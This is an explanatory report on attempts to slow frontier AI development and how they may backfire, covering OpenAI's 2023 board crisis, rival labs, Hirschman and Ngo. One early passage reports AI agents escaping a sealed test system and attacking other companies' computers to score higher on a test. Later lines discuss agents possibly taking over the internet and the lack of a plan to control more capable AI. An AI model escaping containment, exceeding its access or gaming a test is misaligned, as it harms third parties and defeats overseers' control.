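# Failed attempts to slow AI development, and how they can strengthen what they opposed

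## The companies, their overseers and the means of restraining them

Since 2015, people who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly tried to restrain the companies that build it. They have founded rival companies, voted to remove a chief executive, gone to court, resigned and signed public appeals for a slowdown. In this report, an intervention is any deliberate attempt to slow AI development or to limit the power of those who lead it. Several interventions failed, and some appear to have made their targets stronger. To understand how that could happen, it helps to know who runs these companies, who has the legal right to overrule them, and whose cooperation they need.

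### Frontier labs and their leaders

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A model is a program that learns its abilities from vast amounts of data, not from rules written by programmers, and the strongest models take enormous computing power to train. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses computing power to define a frontier model, which it describes as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of refinement. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

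Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Both are co-founders, and both still held those posts at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers started in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis leads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, and Jensen Huang's Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses. All six companies signed a one-page voluntary safety pact at the White House in September 2026, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

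In the same article, Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses the journalist Kevin Roose's portraits of the three leaders. In these portraits, Amodei believes he must build a dangerous technology before reckless people do, and he deeply distrusts Altman. Altman is described as a gifted salesman intent on scale. Hassabis is said to have once expected scientists and world leaders to govern AI from inside a laboratory, and now has to compete in a race he did not want. The portraits are second-hand, but they help to explain why disputes over safety in this industry are so often also disputes over who should be in charge.

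### Why some people want a slowdown

The most serious worry is loss of control, meaning that AI systems might pursue aims their makers never intended and people might be unable to stop them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an example. Its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken out of a sealed test system, got online and attacked the computers of at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The economic damage was minimal.

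Amodei took little comfort from that in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that agents with the same faults and greater abilities might be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This forecast holds only if abilities grow faster than safeguards. Amodei expects this because AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI. According to Axios, Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

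Misuse is a separate danger, because a model that obeys its user can still help that user do harm. Amodei gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples. The Californian law covers both dangers under "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

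Competition makes both dangers worse. Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A lab that slows down while its rival hurries loses customers and investors, and a lab that hurries while its rival slows down takes the lead. Each lab therefore does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, although both might prefer that both slow down. Restraining one lab does not, by itself, change what the others gain by hurrying.

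People who want to slow AI development disagree about how much to slow it. A pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means deliberately slowing development without halting it, so that safeguards can keep up. Amodei wants pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

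Others reject the premise. *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) reports Huang's view that safety and speed do not conflict, and Zuckerberg's view that the market will discipline careless companies because customers will abandon agents that misbehave and courts will hold their makers liable. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for harms that a customer would notice or a company could afford to pay for, and weaker for a disaster that would exceed any company's assets.

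The Canadian lab Cohere objects on different grounds. Its leaders want regulation but fear that a few dominant companies, if exempted from competition law, would write rules for everyone else and become a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race for market share invites the worst outcomes, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that race. Axios also describes economic resistance. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and American policymakers fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China.

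### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

OpenAI's legal structure once gave a handful of people the formal power to stop a frontier lab. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Within a few years, its researchers had found that larger models predicted text better, but these models cost more than a charity could easily raise. OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which raised $1 billion from Microsoft, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*.

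The charity's board of directors sat at the top of OpenAI's structure. The charity wholly owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the profit-making arm, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors were entitled to profits but had no right to govern. Their profits were also capped, and anything above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would go to the charity, as Transformer explains in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

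Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on its board, Confino reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023). Under OpenAI's charter, the directors' primary duty was to humanity, and they had no duty to earn investors a return. They could dismiss the chief executive without consulting or warning investors. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors, but nobody had such a vote at OpenAI.

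The board had six members at the time. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for the company. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority against Altman and Brockman therefore required all four of the other members.

OpenAI's charity also had some outside supervision, from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its articles of incorporation set out its charitable purpose, and the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm placed that purpose above all else. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, appealed to the attorneys general on this basis. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz,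 likewise urges public authorities to stay alert, given the risk that the commercial entities would put profit before the nonprofit purpose.

In practice, OpenAI's board depended on money and computers it did not own. Each new model cost more than the last, so the company always needed another round of funding, which gave Microsoft leverage that the legal documents did not. Microsoft also supplied the computers, and Confino describes the option of withholding them as a bigger trump card than any threat over future funding.

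OpenAI also had some 750 employees whose skills competitors wanted, and many of them held shares in its commercial arm. In November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). The Information reported that the planned purchase was for up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Divided evenly among 750 people, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each. The actual division would have been far from even, and other investors could sell too, but the figure gives a rough idea of what employees stood to lose if the company's value collapsed.

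The board had undisputed legal authority over OpenAI, but most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave or in resources that belonged to Microsoft. Directors could therefore lose the company even if they won every vote. Alliance for Justice, an American association of advocacy groups, concluded that OpenAI's charitable arm had failed to anticipate the power of employees who threaten to leave.

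OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025 and removed the ceiling on profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints and can replace the commercial company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But it owns only 26% of the shares, while Microsoft owns roughly 27% and investors and current and former employees own 47%. Altman sits on the foundation's board.

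### The AI safety community and effective altruism

Many of the people behind the interventions belong to what insiders call the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought their concerns to a wide readership and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. The community is distinct from effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good, but the two overlap heavily. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes them as deeply entangled, with shared donors and conferences, and credits effective altruism with much of the field's early money and talent.

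Effective altruists had close ties to the labs from early on. Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to effective altruism, gave OpenAI at least $30 million, and one of its executives, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky, whose wife was among Anthropic's founders, later resigned to avoid a conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, took his seat. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, served on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that supports effective altruist projects. The newsletter Understanding AI, which describes these links, finds nothing improper in them.

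They do leave outsiders unsure of the community's motives. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, as saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, observed that outsiders struggle to trust stated motives when these tend to produce the same results as deliberately pursuing power.

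### The means of restraint

People who want to restrain a frontier lab have used six main means. Some are open only to insiders, meaning the lab's directors, executives and employees.

| Means | Who can use it | The power it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a rival | Researchers with wealthy backers | The pull of a successful example on customers, recruits and competitors |
| Board action | Directors | Legal authority to appoint and dismiss the chief executive |
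| Lawsuit | Parties with a legal claim, and state attorneys general | A court's power to enforce a duty, such as a charity's stated purpose |
| Resignation | Executives and staff | The lab's need for scarce skills, and the publicity a departure attracts |
| Open letter | Anyone, though insiders and eminent scientists carry most weight | The number and standing of the signatories |
| Legislation | Elected lawmakers | The state's power to compel and to punish |

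Board votes, court orders and statutes bind a company whether or not it agrees, but a rival, a resignation or an open letter has an effect only if somebody else responds. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 2026, depends on such a response because it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier labs.

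Legislation has the widest reach because one statute can cover every lab within a government's jurisdiction and so change the incentives that make each of them hurry. Its effect depends on the duties lawmakers include. Under the Californian act, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations carry civil penalties. The act imposes duties of disclosure and care but does not limit how fast a lab that meets them may train its next model. Amodei's outline for federal legislation, published in November 2026, goes further. It includes risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, and speed limits on the use of AI to build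 more capable AI.

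## What counts as backfiring

### Comparing the outcome with the counterfactual

An intervention backfires when the thing it opposed ends up stronger than it would have been without the intervention. Growth after an intervention is therefore not enough to show that it backfired. Suppose campaigners protest against a lab in January and the lab has doubled in size by December. The lab might have doubled anyway, or it might have tripled without the protest, in which case the protest worked even though it may look like a failure to those involved.

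An attempt to slow AI development backfires if, at some later date, its target is stronger than it would have been without the attempt. The attempt succeeds if its target is weaker, and simply fails if the difference is too small to matter. Nobody can observe how strong the target would have been without the attempt, so anyone who alleges a backfire has to estimate it, and most disagreements about particular cases are about that estimate.

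Four outcomes are easy to confuse. In the invented examples below, several researchers resign to stop their lab from releasing a model.

| Outcome | The thing opposed, compared with the counterfactual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire | Stronger | The lab releases the model early, because the people who left would have held it up |
| Plain failure | No different | The lab releases the model on the planned day |
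| Success at too high a price | Weaker, but the cost outweighs the gain | The lab delays the model by a month and abandons a valuable medical project that the researchers ran |
| Defeat that helps later | No weaker at first, weaker afterwards | The lab releases the model on time, but the publicity leads lawmakers to require outside testing the next year |

S₁ − S₀ does not include the researchers' own losses. If they resign and give up very valuable shares but the lab carries on exactly as before, their resignation has failed without backfiring. Their loss contributes to a backfire only if it also strengthens the lab.

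Whether an attempt backfired can depend on when its effects are judged. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) gives an example from English poor relief. Critics had long argued that relief encouraged idleness and so created poverty. In 1834 they got their way, and a new Poor Law made the workhouse the only form of public assistance, with conditions harsh enough to deter people from seeking it. This was a defeat for anyone who favoured generous relief. But the new system provoked riots and literary protest, including Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, and it discredited the critics' argument for a long time. Hirschman suggests that this may be one reason welfare legislation later advanced rather smoothly in England. Someone assessing the defeat in 1910 would therefore have reached a quite different conclusion than in 1840.

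A claim that an attempt backfired needs a date at which the outcome is judged. So does the claim that a defeat laid the groundwork for something better, which the losers of almost any fight can console themselves with.

### A leader's power and the pace of the field

Some interventions aim to reduce a leader's power and others to slow the whole field. Many people want both, but an intervention can achieve one while setting back the other. Suppose a board permanently dismisses a chief executive, and a third of the researchers then leave to found two new labs. The chief executive has lost power, but there are now three competing labs instead of one, each with a reason to hurry.

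A law can also slow the whole field and still backfire by making its leader more powerful. An expensive licensing law, for example, might slow every lab but drive the smallest out of business, leaving the largest with less competition. Cohere's fear of a cartel of dominant companies is similar.

Two people can agree on every fact about an intervention and still disagree about whether it backfired. Someone who mainly fears haste will judge it by its effect on the pace of development, while someone who thinks the technology will arrive at about the same time regardless will care more about who controls it.

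### Hirschman's warning about claims of perversity

Predictions that a reform will make things worse are much older than AI. Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a book expanded from his lecture, traces three stock arguments against reform back to the French Revolution and its aftermath. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility argument is that it will make no real difference, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger an earlier achievement that people value.

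Perversity corresponds to backfire, futility to plain failure, and jeopardy to one version of success that does too much harm. Hirschman points out that it is hard to argue that a reform is both perverse and futile, since it cannot have a powerful opposite effect and no effect. So the two arguments usually come from different critics.

Hirschman accepts that perverse effects occur, but doubts that they are nearly as common as people claim. More often, a side effect reduces a policy's benefit but "some positive margin survives". Compulsory seat belts, for instance, may make some drivers less careful, but are quite unlikely to increase the total number of fatal accidents.

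Hirschman had also investigated a supposed backfire himself, that of Law 200, a land reform Colombia passed in 1936 to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that landowners had responded by evicting their tenants, leaving them as landless labourers. After studying the historical record, Hirschman concluded that these accounts had defamed the law, which had several useful accomplishments. Conservatives and radicals alike had repeated the story of its failure without checking it. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) describes a similar habit in recent policy debates, where evidence sometimes supports the three arguments but they are often "evidence-free speculations".

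Hirschman's optimism may not apply to frontier labs. He thinks perverse effects are rare partly because governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so they can notice and correct mistakes. A board that dismisses a famous chief executive does so once and has little chance to adjust. The executive can also fight back with help from investors and staff. Backfires may well be more common among drastic actions at AI companies than among ordinary social reforms, although this does not show that any particular action backfired.

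In a later essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman warned reformers against the opposite error, which is being so alert to perverse effects that they do nothing. He recalled an American proposal to deduct child support automatically from the wages of absent parents, most of them fathers. Someone circulated a memorandum listing what might go wrong. Unmarried fathers might take jobs off the books, move to another state under a new identity, or press women to have abortions. These reactions were all conceivable, but listing them gives almost no indication of how many people would react that way.

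### Pessimization and the reply to it

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, is more pessimistic about reformers. In *What just happened?* he uses "pessimization" to mean people's tendency to produce the opposite of their stated goals. His main example is safety researchers at the labs, whose work he believes helped speed up the technology they were worried about.

Ngo describes three forms of pessimization. In direct pessimization, an opponent deliberately does whatever will hurt you most, perhaps out of revenge or to deter others. In indirect pessimization, your own efforts help other people do the opposite of what you want. For example, early warnings that advanced AI would be enormously powerful inspired some listeners to build it. In perverse pessimization, a group works against its own aim. Its leaders may be afraid of solving the problem because they owe their standing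 to it, or members may flout the group's values to show how powerful they are within it.

Critics reply that Ngo is describing ordinary failure and judging it against an imaginary movement that never makes mistakes. People who care about a problem gather where the problem is, so they will be nearby if it gets worse, just as firefighters are present at most large fires. They also make mistakes, and a single mistake against powerful opponents can undo years of good work. Opportunists may borrow their language to raise money. None of this shows that the movement did more harm than whoever would have taken its place. These critics suggest that without the AI safety community, the people thinking about advanced AI in its early years would have been enthusiasts who barely noticed the risks.

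In his answer, Ngo agreed that the concept could demoralise people and become an insult that factions throw at each other, and that "do not pessimize" is a poor guide to action. But he thought the same objection would apply to the idea of a coordination failure, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Although each such failure has its own ordinary causes, a general name can still help people recognise the pattern and look for a common remedy. He favours virtues such as integrity and courage as the remedy. He also hopes to describe the mechanisms of pessimization more precisely, and said that failing to do so should count significantly against the concept.

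The critics are more convincing than Ngo about particular cases. He compares outcomes with a group's stated goals, but the opposite of what a group wanted can happen without the group causing it. Ngo also says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to reason reliably about consequences on that scale.

He is right, however, that counterfactuals are easy to abuse. History could have gone so many ways that people can usually imagine an alternative that flatters them. The claim that things would have been worse without a lab is no easier to check than the claim that they would have been better, and people who work at the lab have strong personal reasons to believe the first.

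### Why dramatic failures are easier to remember

Ngo's claim is about a tendency, so it depends on how often interventions backfire, and the cases people remember are a poor sample. Part of the problem, as Hirschman noticed, is that we pay little attention to welcome side effects, because they do not create urgent problems, and tend to overlook policies with hardly any side effects.

Some successful attempts to slow development at a frontier lab may leave no public trace. If an engineer privately persuades a manager to postpone a risky release, neither has much reason to talk about it afterwards, whereas a chief executive losing his job and getting it back is news all over the world.

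This selection effect could make backfiring look much more common than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 interventions, 10 backfire, 30 do some good and 60 change nothing. The public hears about 8 of the backfires, 6 of the successes and 6 of those that changed nothing. Backfires then make up 40% of the 20 known cases, although the true rate is 10%.

Some harm is also hidden. For example, the engineer's manager might resent the objection and keep the next risky plan secret. But a prevented disaster is especially hard to count, because the evidence for it is that nothing happened.

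### Four tests for a claim of backfire

Since nobody can rerun history, a claim of backfire has to rest on indirect evidence. Four tests are useful.

1. There should be a traceable mechanism. It should be possible to name the people who acted differently because of the intervention, and to show from documents or testimony how their actions strengthened its target. A plausible story is not enough, as the supposed failure of Law 200 shows.
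2. The timing should fit. The target's gains should begin, or speed up, after the intervention. If they were already under way, something else was driving them at the start, though the intervention could still have added to them.
3. Similar companies or people that faced no intervention should have gained less. They give a rough estimate of S₀. The estimate is least reliable when trouble at one company sends customers and staff to the company chosen for comparison.
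4. The gains should have gone to the thing opposed. If campaigners set out to weaken a chief executive and the investors end up with more power, the chief executive may not have gained at all. Nor does gaining from an event prove that it caused the gain, since a general boom benefits nearly everyone.

The third test comes closest to measuring the effect, but there are only a few frontier labs and they all influence one another. In practice, judging whether an attempt backfired therefore depends largely on how well the mechanism is documented.

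### OpenAI's valuation as a test case

OpenAI's valuation has risen more than fourteenfold since November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. That increase does not by itself prove that the board's action made the company stronger.

The timing gives little support to that conclusion. In April 2023 investors valued OpenAI at $27–29 billion, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI Concludes Share Sale Valued at $86 Billion*. By October, a month before the dismissal, the company was negotiating the sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times as much, as Fortune (2023) reported. The dismissal delayed the sale, but it eventually went through at the same valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). This is no evidence that the crisis raised the valuation, and only weak evidence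 that it left investors' opinion of the company unchanged, because buyers may simply have kept to a price they had discussed before the crisis.

For comparison, in December 2023 Anthropic was worth $18.4 billion before new investment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeking to raise $750 million in funding round* (2023). Heeter, Gardizy and Mascarenhas give a lower figure of $15 billion in *Anthropic to Raise $750 Million in Menlo Ventures-Led Deal*. They add that this was more than three times the valuation that spring, so the spring valuation must have been below $5 billion.

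Three years later, both companies were worth more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI raised $11 billion on 6 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026).

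| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | $27–29 billion | Less than $5 billion |
| Late 2023 | $86 billion | $15–18.4 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Growth since late 2023 | About 15 times | About 95 to 117 times |

Before the listing, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.26–1.4 trillion, according to The Information's *The Anthropic-OpenAI Valuation Gap*. Even the bottom of that range is 68 times the Reuters figure for 2023, so the gap does not depend on investors' excitement on the first day of trading.

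It would be just as wrong to conclude that the board's action badly damaged OpenAI. If OpenAI's value had grown 95 times, it would now be worth more than $8 trillion, well above the $5.1 trillion of Apple, the world's most valuable company. A small company can multiply its value more easily than a large one, and Anthropic may have picked up customers who were alarmed by the turmoil at OpenAI. Anthropic's sales also grew faster, which helps explain the difference. Deutscher reports that its quarterly revenue grew by 1,127% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 77%, to $50 billion. The comparison with Anthropic doesn't establish how the dismissal affected OpenAI's value, but it shows that a lab could grow enormously in these years without a failed attempt to remove its leader.

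The same figures show that a leading company can lose ground to a rival while investment in the field grows. Using the Reuters figure for Anthropic, OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined value fell from 82% to 42%, while the combined value grew about 29-fold.

None of these numbers measures Altman's power inside OpenAI. A chief executive can gain more power in a company while it falls behind a competitor. To find out whether Altman gained power, one would have to compare who sat on the board before and after November 2023, and establish who was still able and willing to dismiss him.

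## Founding a rival company to restrain the leader

People who distrust the leading AI company have often responded by founding another one. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google. Several senior researchers later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founders Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever each later founded their own AI companies. A new lab can reduce the leader's dominance, but it also adds a competitor to the race.

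### Four companies, each a reply to another lab

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, according to Tom's Hardware, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and if it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Musk shared the worry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk, testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said Google back then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and "there was no counterbalance".

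Musk feared concentrated power as well as accidents. He wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, he told his co-founders that DeepMind was becoming more likely to succeed every year.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised how much it would cost to compete. Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year, though he believed less than $10 billion of it would ultimately be enough to build AGI. Musk had given at least $38 million, according to Fortune (2026). The founders discussed creating a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to be its chief executive and majority owner. Two of his co-founders objected that he would hold too much power if the company built AGI (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal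 battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*), which was much the same objection Musk had to Hassabis.

Musk lost the argument and left in 2018. In court he said he had never opposed a for-profit arm, provided its profits were capped and it closed once someone had "figured out" AGI. A year after he left, OpenAI turned to Microsoft for money and ended up depending on it, although the founders had wanted to keep AI out of the hands of another technology giant.

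Dario Amodei recalls entering the field in 2014 hoping AI would speed up the search for treatments for disease. He soon came to see serious risks as well, and asked himself whether he should work on AI at all. He went on to become one of OpenAI's research leaders, but he and a group of colleagues fell out with the company's management and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they would put safety first.

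Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same spring he signed a public call for a pause. He said he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking" AI because he believed the existing labs were training their models to be politically correct. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. He was worried about commercial pressure, and said the company would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

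Each founder was worried about something different: Google's dominance, OpenAI's management, political bias, and the need to sell products. Only some of these worries were about the speed of AI development, so a new company could succeed on its founders' terms without slowing it.

### The argument for a careful builder

The reasoning behind a safety-minded lab has three premises.

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
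2. It is better for a careful company to build it than a careless one.
3. A careful company at the front can set standards that others copy, do safety research on the most capable models, and call for restraint with more authority than an outsider.

If all three premises hold, people who are afraid of AI should build it and try to stay near the front. Altman's email to Musk contains the first premise. Amodei defends the second in his recent writing. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

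Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described the company's thinking bluntly in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026): "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He spoke as a critic, although he considered the company's efforts genuine.

Anyone who thinks of themselves as careful can use this argument. OpenAI's founders used it against Google, and Anthropic's founders could then use it against OpenAI. It contains no rule for when to stop founding labs, and the founders judge for themselves how careful they are.

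The second premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a careful lab usually operates alongside a careless one rather than replacing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless lab has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careful lab 4%. Replacing the careless lab with the careful one would lower the risk to 4%, but if both operate and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 13.6%. To bring that back to 10%, the careful lab would have to use its influence to cut its rival's risk to 6.25%.

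The case for founding a careful lab is stronger if the first lab to build very powerful AI could use it to protect everyone from later, more careless labs. But that would give a single company enormous power, which OpenAI's founders said they wanted to prevent. Without that protection, the case depends mostly on how the careful lab influences other labs and how much it speeds them up.

A lab's caution may not be enough to make its AI safe. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said after Coxon's resignation that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making an AI system obey its creators if it is more capable than people. He put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low.

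### How safety researchers sped up the race

Ngo's essay *What just happened?* makes the most detailed case that safety-minded builders sped up the AI race. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw part of this history himself. For other parts, he relies on colleagues' accounts and two books, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

Ngo begins with the size of OpenAI's language models, which learn by predicting text. GPT-1, the company's first, was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Sutskever. Amodei pushed to make its successors much larger, arguing in part that safety researchers needed a model capable enough to discuss human values with people. He led an effort to train GPT-3, released in 2020, on 10,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips at once. Before leaving OpenAI, he also helped publish a paper on "scaling laws", the regular improvement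 of models as they get more data and computing power. Ngo thinks this paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He first wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold the paper back, but retracted that claim after readers pointed him to other evidence.

The next step in Ngo's account is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Amodei, developed the method as a step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. They used it first on simple tasks in toy environments, then on language models.

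It turned out to make the models far more useful. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo that this comparison may overstate the technique's benefit, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the kind of people who were judging it.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew on that work and on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, had described WebGPT as a safety project because a model that could look things up might be more honest. This persuaded several safety-minded colleagues to work on it. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into the field, and Ngo calls its launch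 one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

The most direct evidence on whether founding OpenAI backfired comes from DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models because they expected progress to come from other methods, such as training AI in simulated worlds. Then Irving moved there from OpenAI. In Mallaby's account, Irving told his new colleagues that they had to do better, and his arrival was the deciding factor in the lab's turn to language models. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hassabis had doubted that the technique would work, but concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". So the lab that OpenAI's founders most wanted to counter learned how to build a better product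 from OpenAI's work and from one of OpenAI's former safety researchers.

Ngo tells a similar story about Anthropic. The company's first paper proposed training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and argued that researchers could now tackle the problem directly because capable general-purpose models existed. Ngo objects that Anthropic was building the assistant so it would have something to make safe, and that this assistant was a forerunner of Claude. He also thinks Amodei overlooks how much his own work at OpenAI created the race that Anthropic says it is trying to make safer.

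### Would it have happened anyway?

In reply to part of this account, Christiano argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, without human comparisons. Ngo finds that hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own results. He also cites an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which by his account was not trained on human comparisons and produced "fairly unhinged outputs".

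A broader reply is that large language models would have been developed anyway, because chips were getting cheaper and Google's researchers had invented the type of neural network on which GPT was based. Hao argues instead that these models could have arisen only at OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Altman's talent for raising money. She reports that Google's executives declined to pool the company's computers for one giant model until ChatGPT threatened its business. Ngo sides with her critics on this point because he thinks she underrates Moore's law, the tendency of chips to become rapidly more powerful for the same price.

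If he is right, large language models would have been built eventually without safety researchers, who only made them arrive sooner. The earlier arrival still matters a great deal to someone who wants more time to make AI safe. The case for joining the race rests on the premise that somebody would have built the technology anyway, but it holds only if they would have done so about as soon.

Ngo has another answer to people who say somebody else would have done it. He argues that in the years before ChatGPT, that somebody would most likely have been another group of safety-minded researchers who were telling themselves the same thing. Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT and chose not to release it, for which Ngo gives it credit. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom only briefly. This supports the view that one lab's restraint achieves little, but it also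 supports Ngo's complaint, because many people at both labs said they wanted to prevent a race but failed to coordinate.

Smaller acts of restraint are just as hard to interpret. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew more than a year before most of the field that models do better when told to reason step by step, and kept fairly quiet about it for fear of speeding up progress. Others found the method anyway, and keeping quiet may have delayed the discovery or made no difference.

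People who hold back also tend to be overlooked. One researcher, replying to Ngo, recalled that in early 2023 his group discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them think in writing. The group published none of them. It received almost no credit for this, and had trouble raising money and keeping its staff. He thought that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known.

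Ngo's evidence of a backfire is strong in one respect, because he can name the people involved and trace how their work spread from one lab to another. But nobody has measured the size of the effect, since there was no similar AI industry without safety-minded researchers to compare against. Estimates of the speedup range from almost nothing to several years. The founding of OpenAI probably sped up the whole field, so it backfired on anyone who wanted AI to arrive slowly. Musk and Altman still got part of what they wanted, because Google doesn't have the field to itself.

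### What a careful lab can achieve

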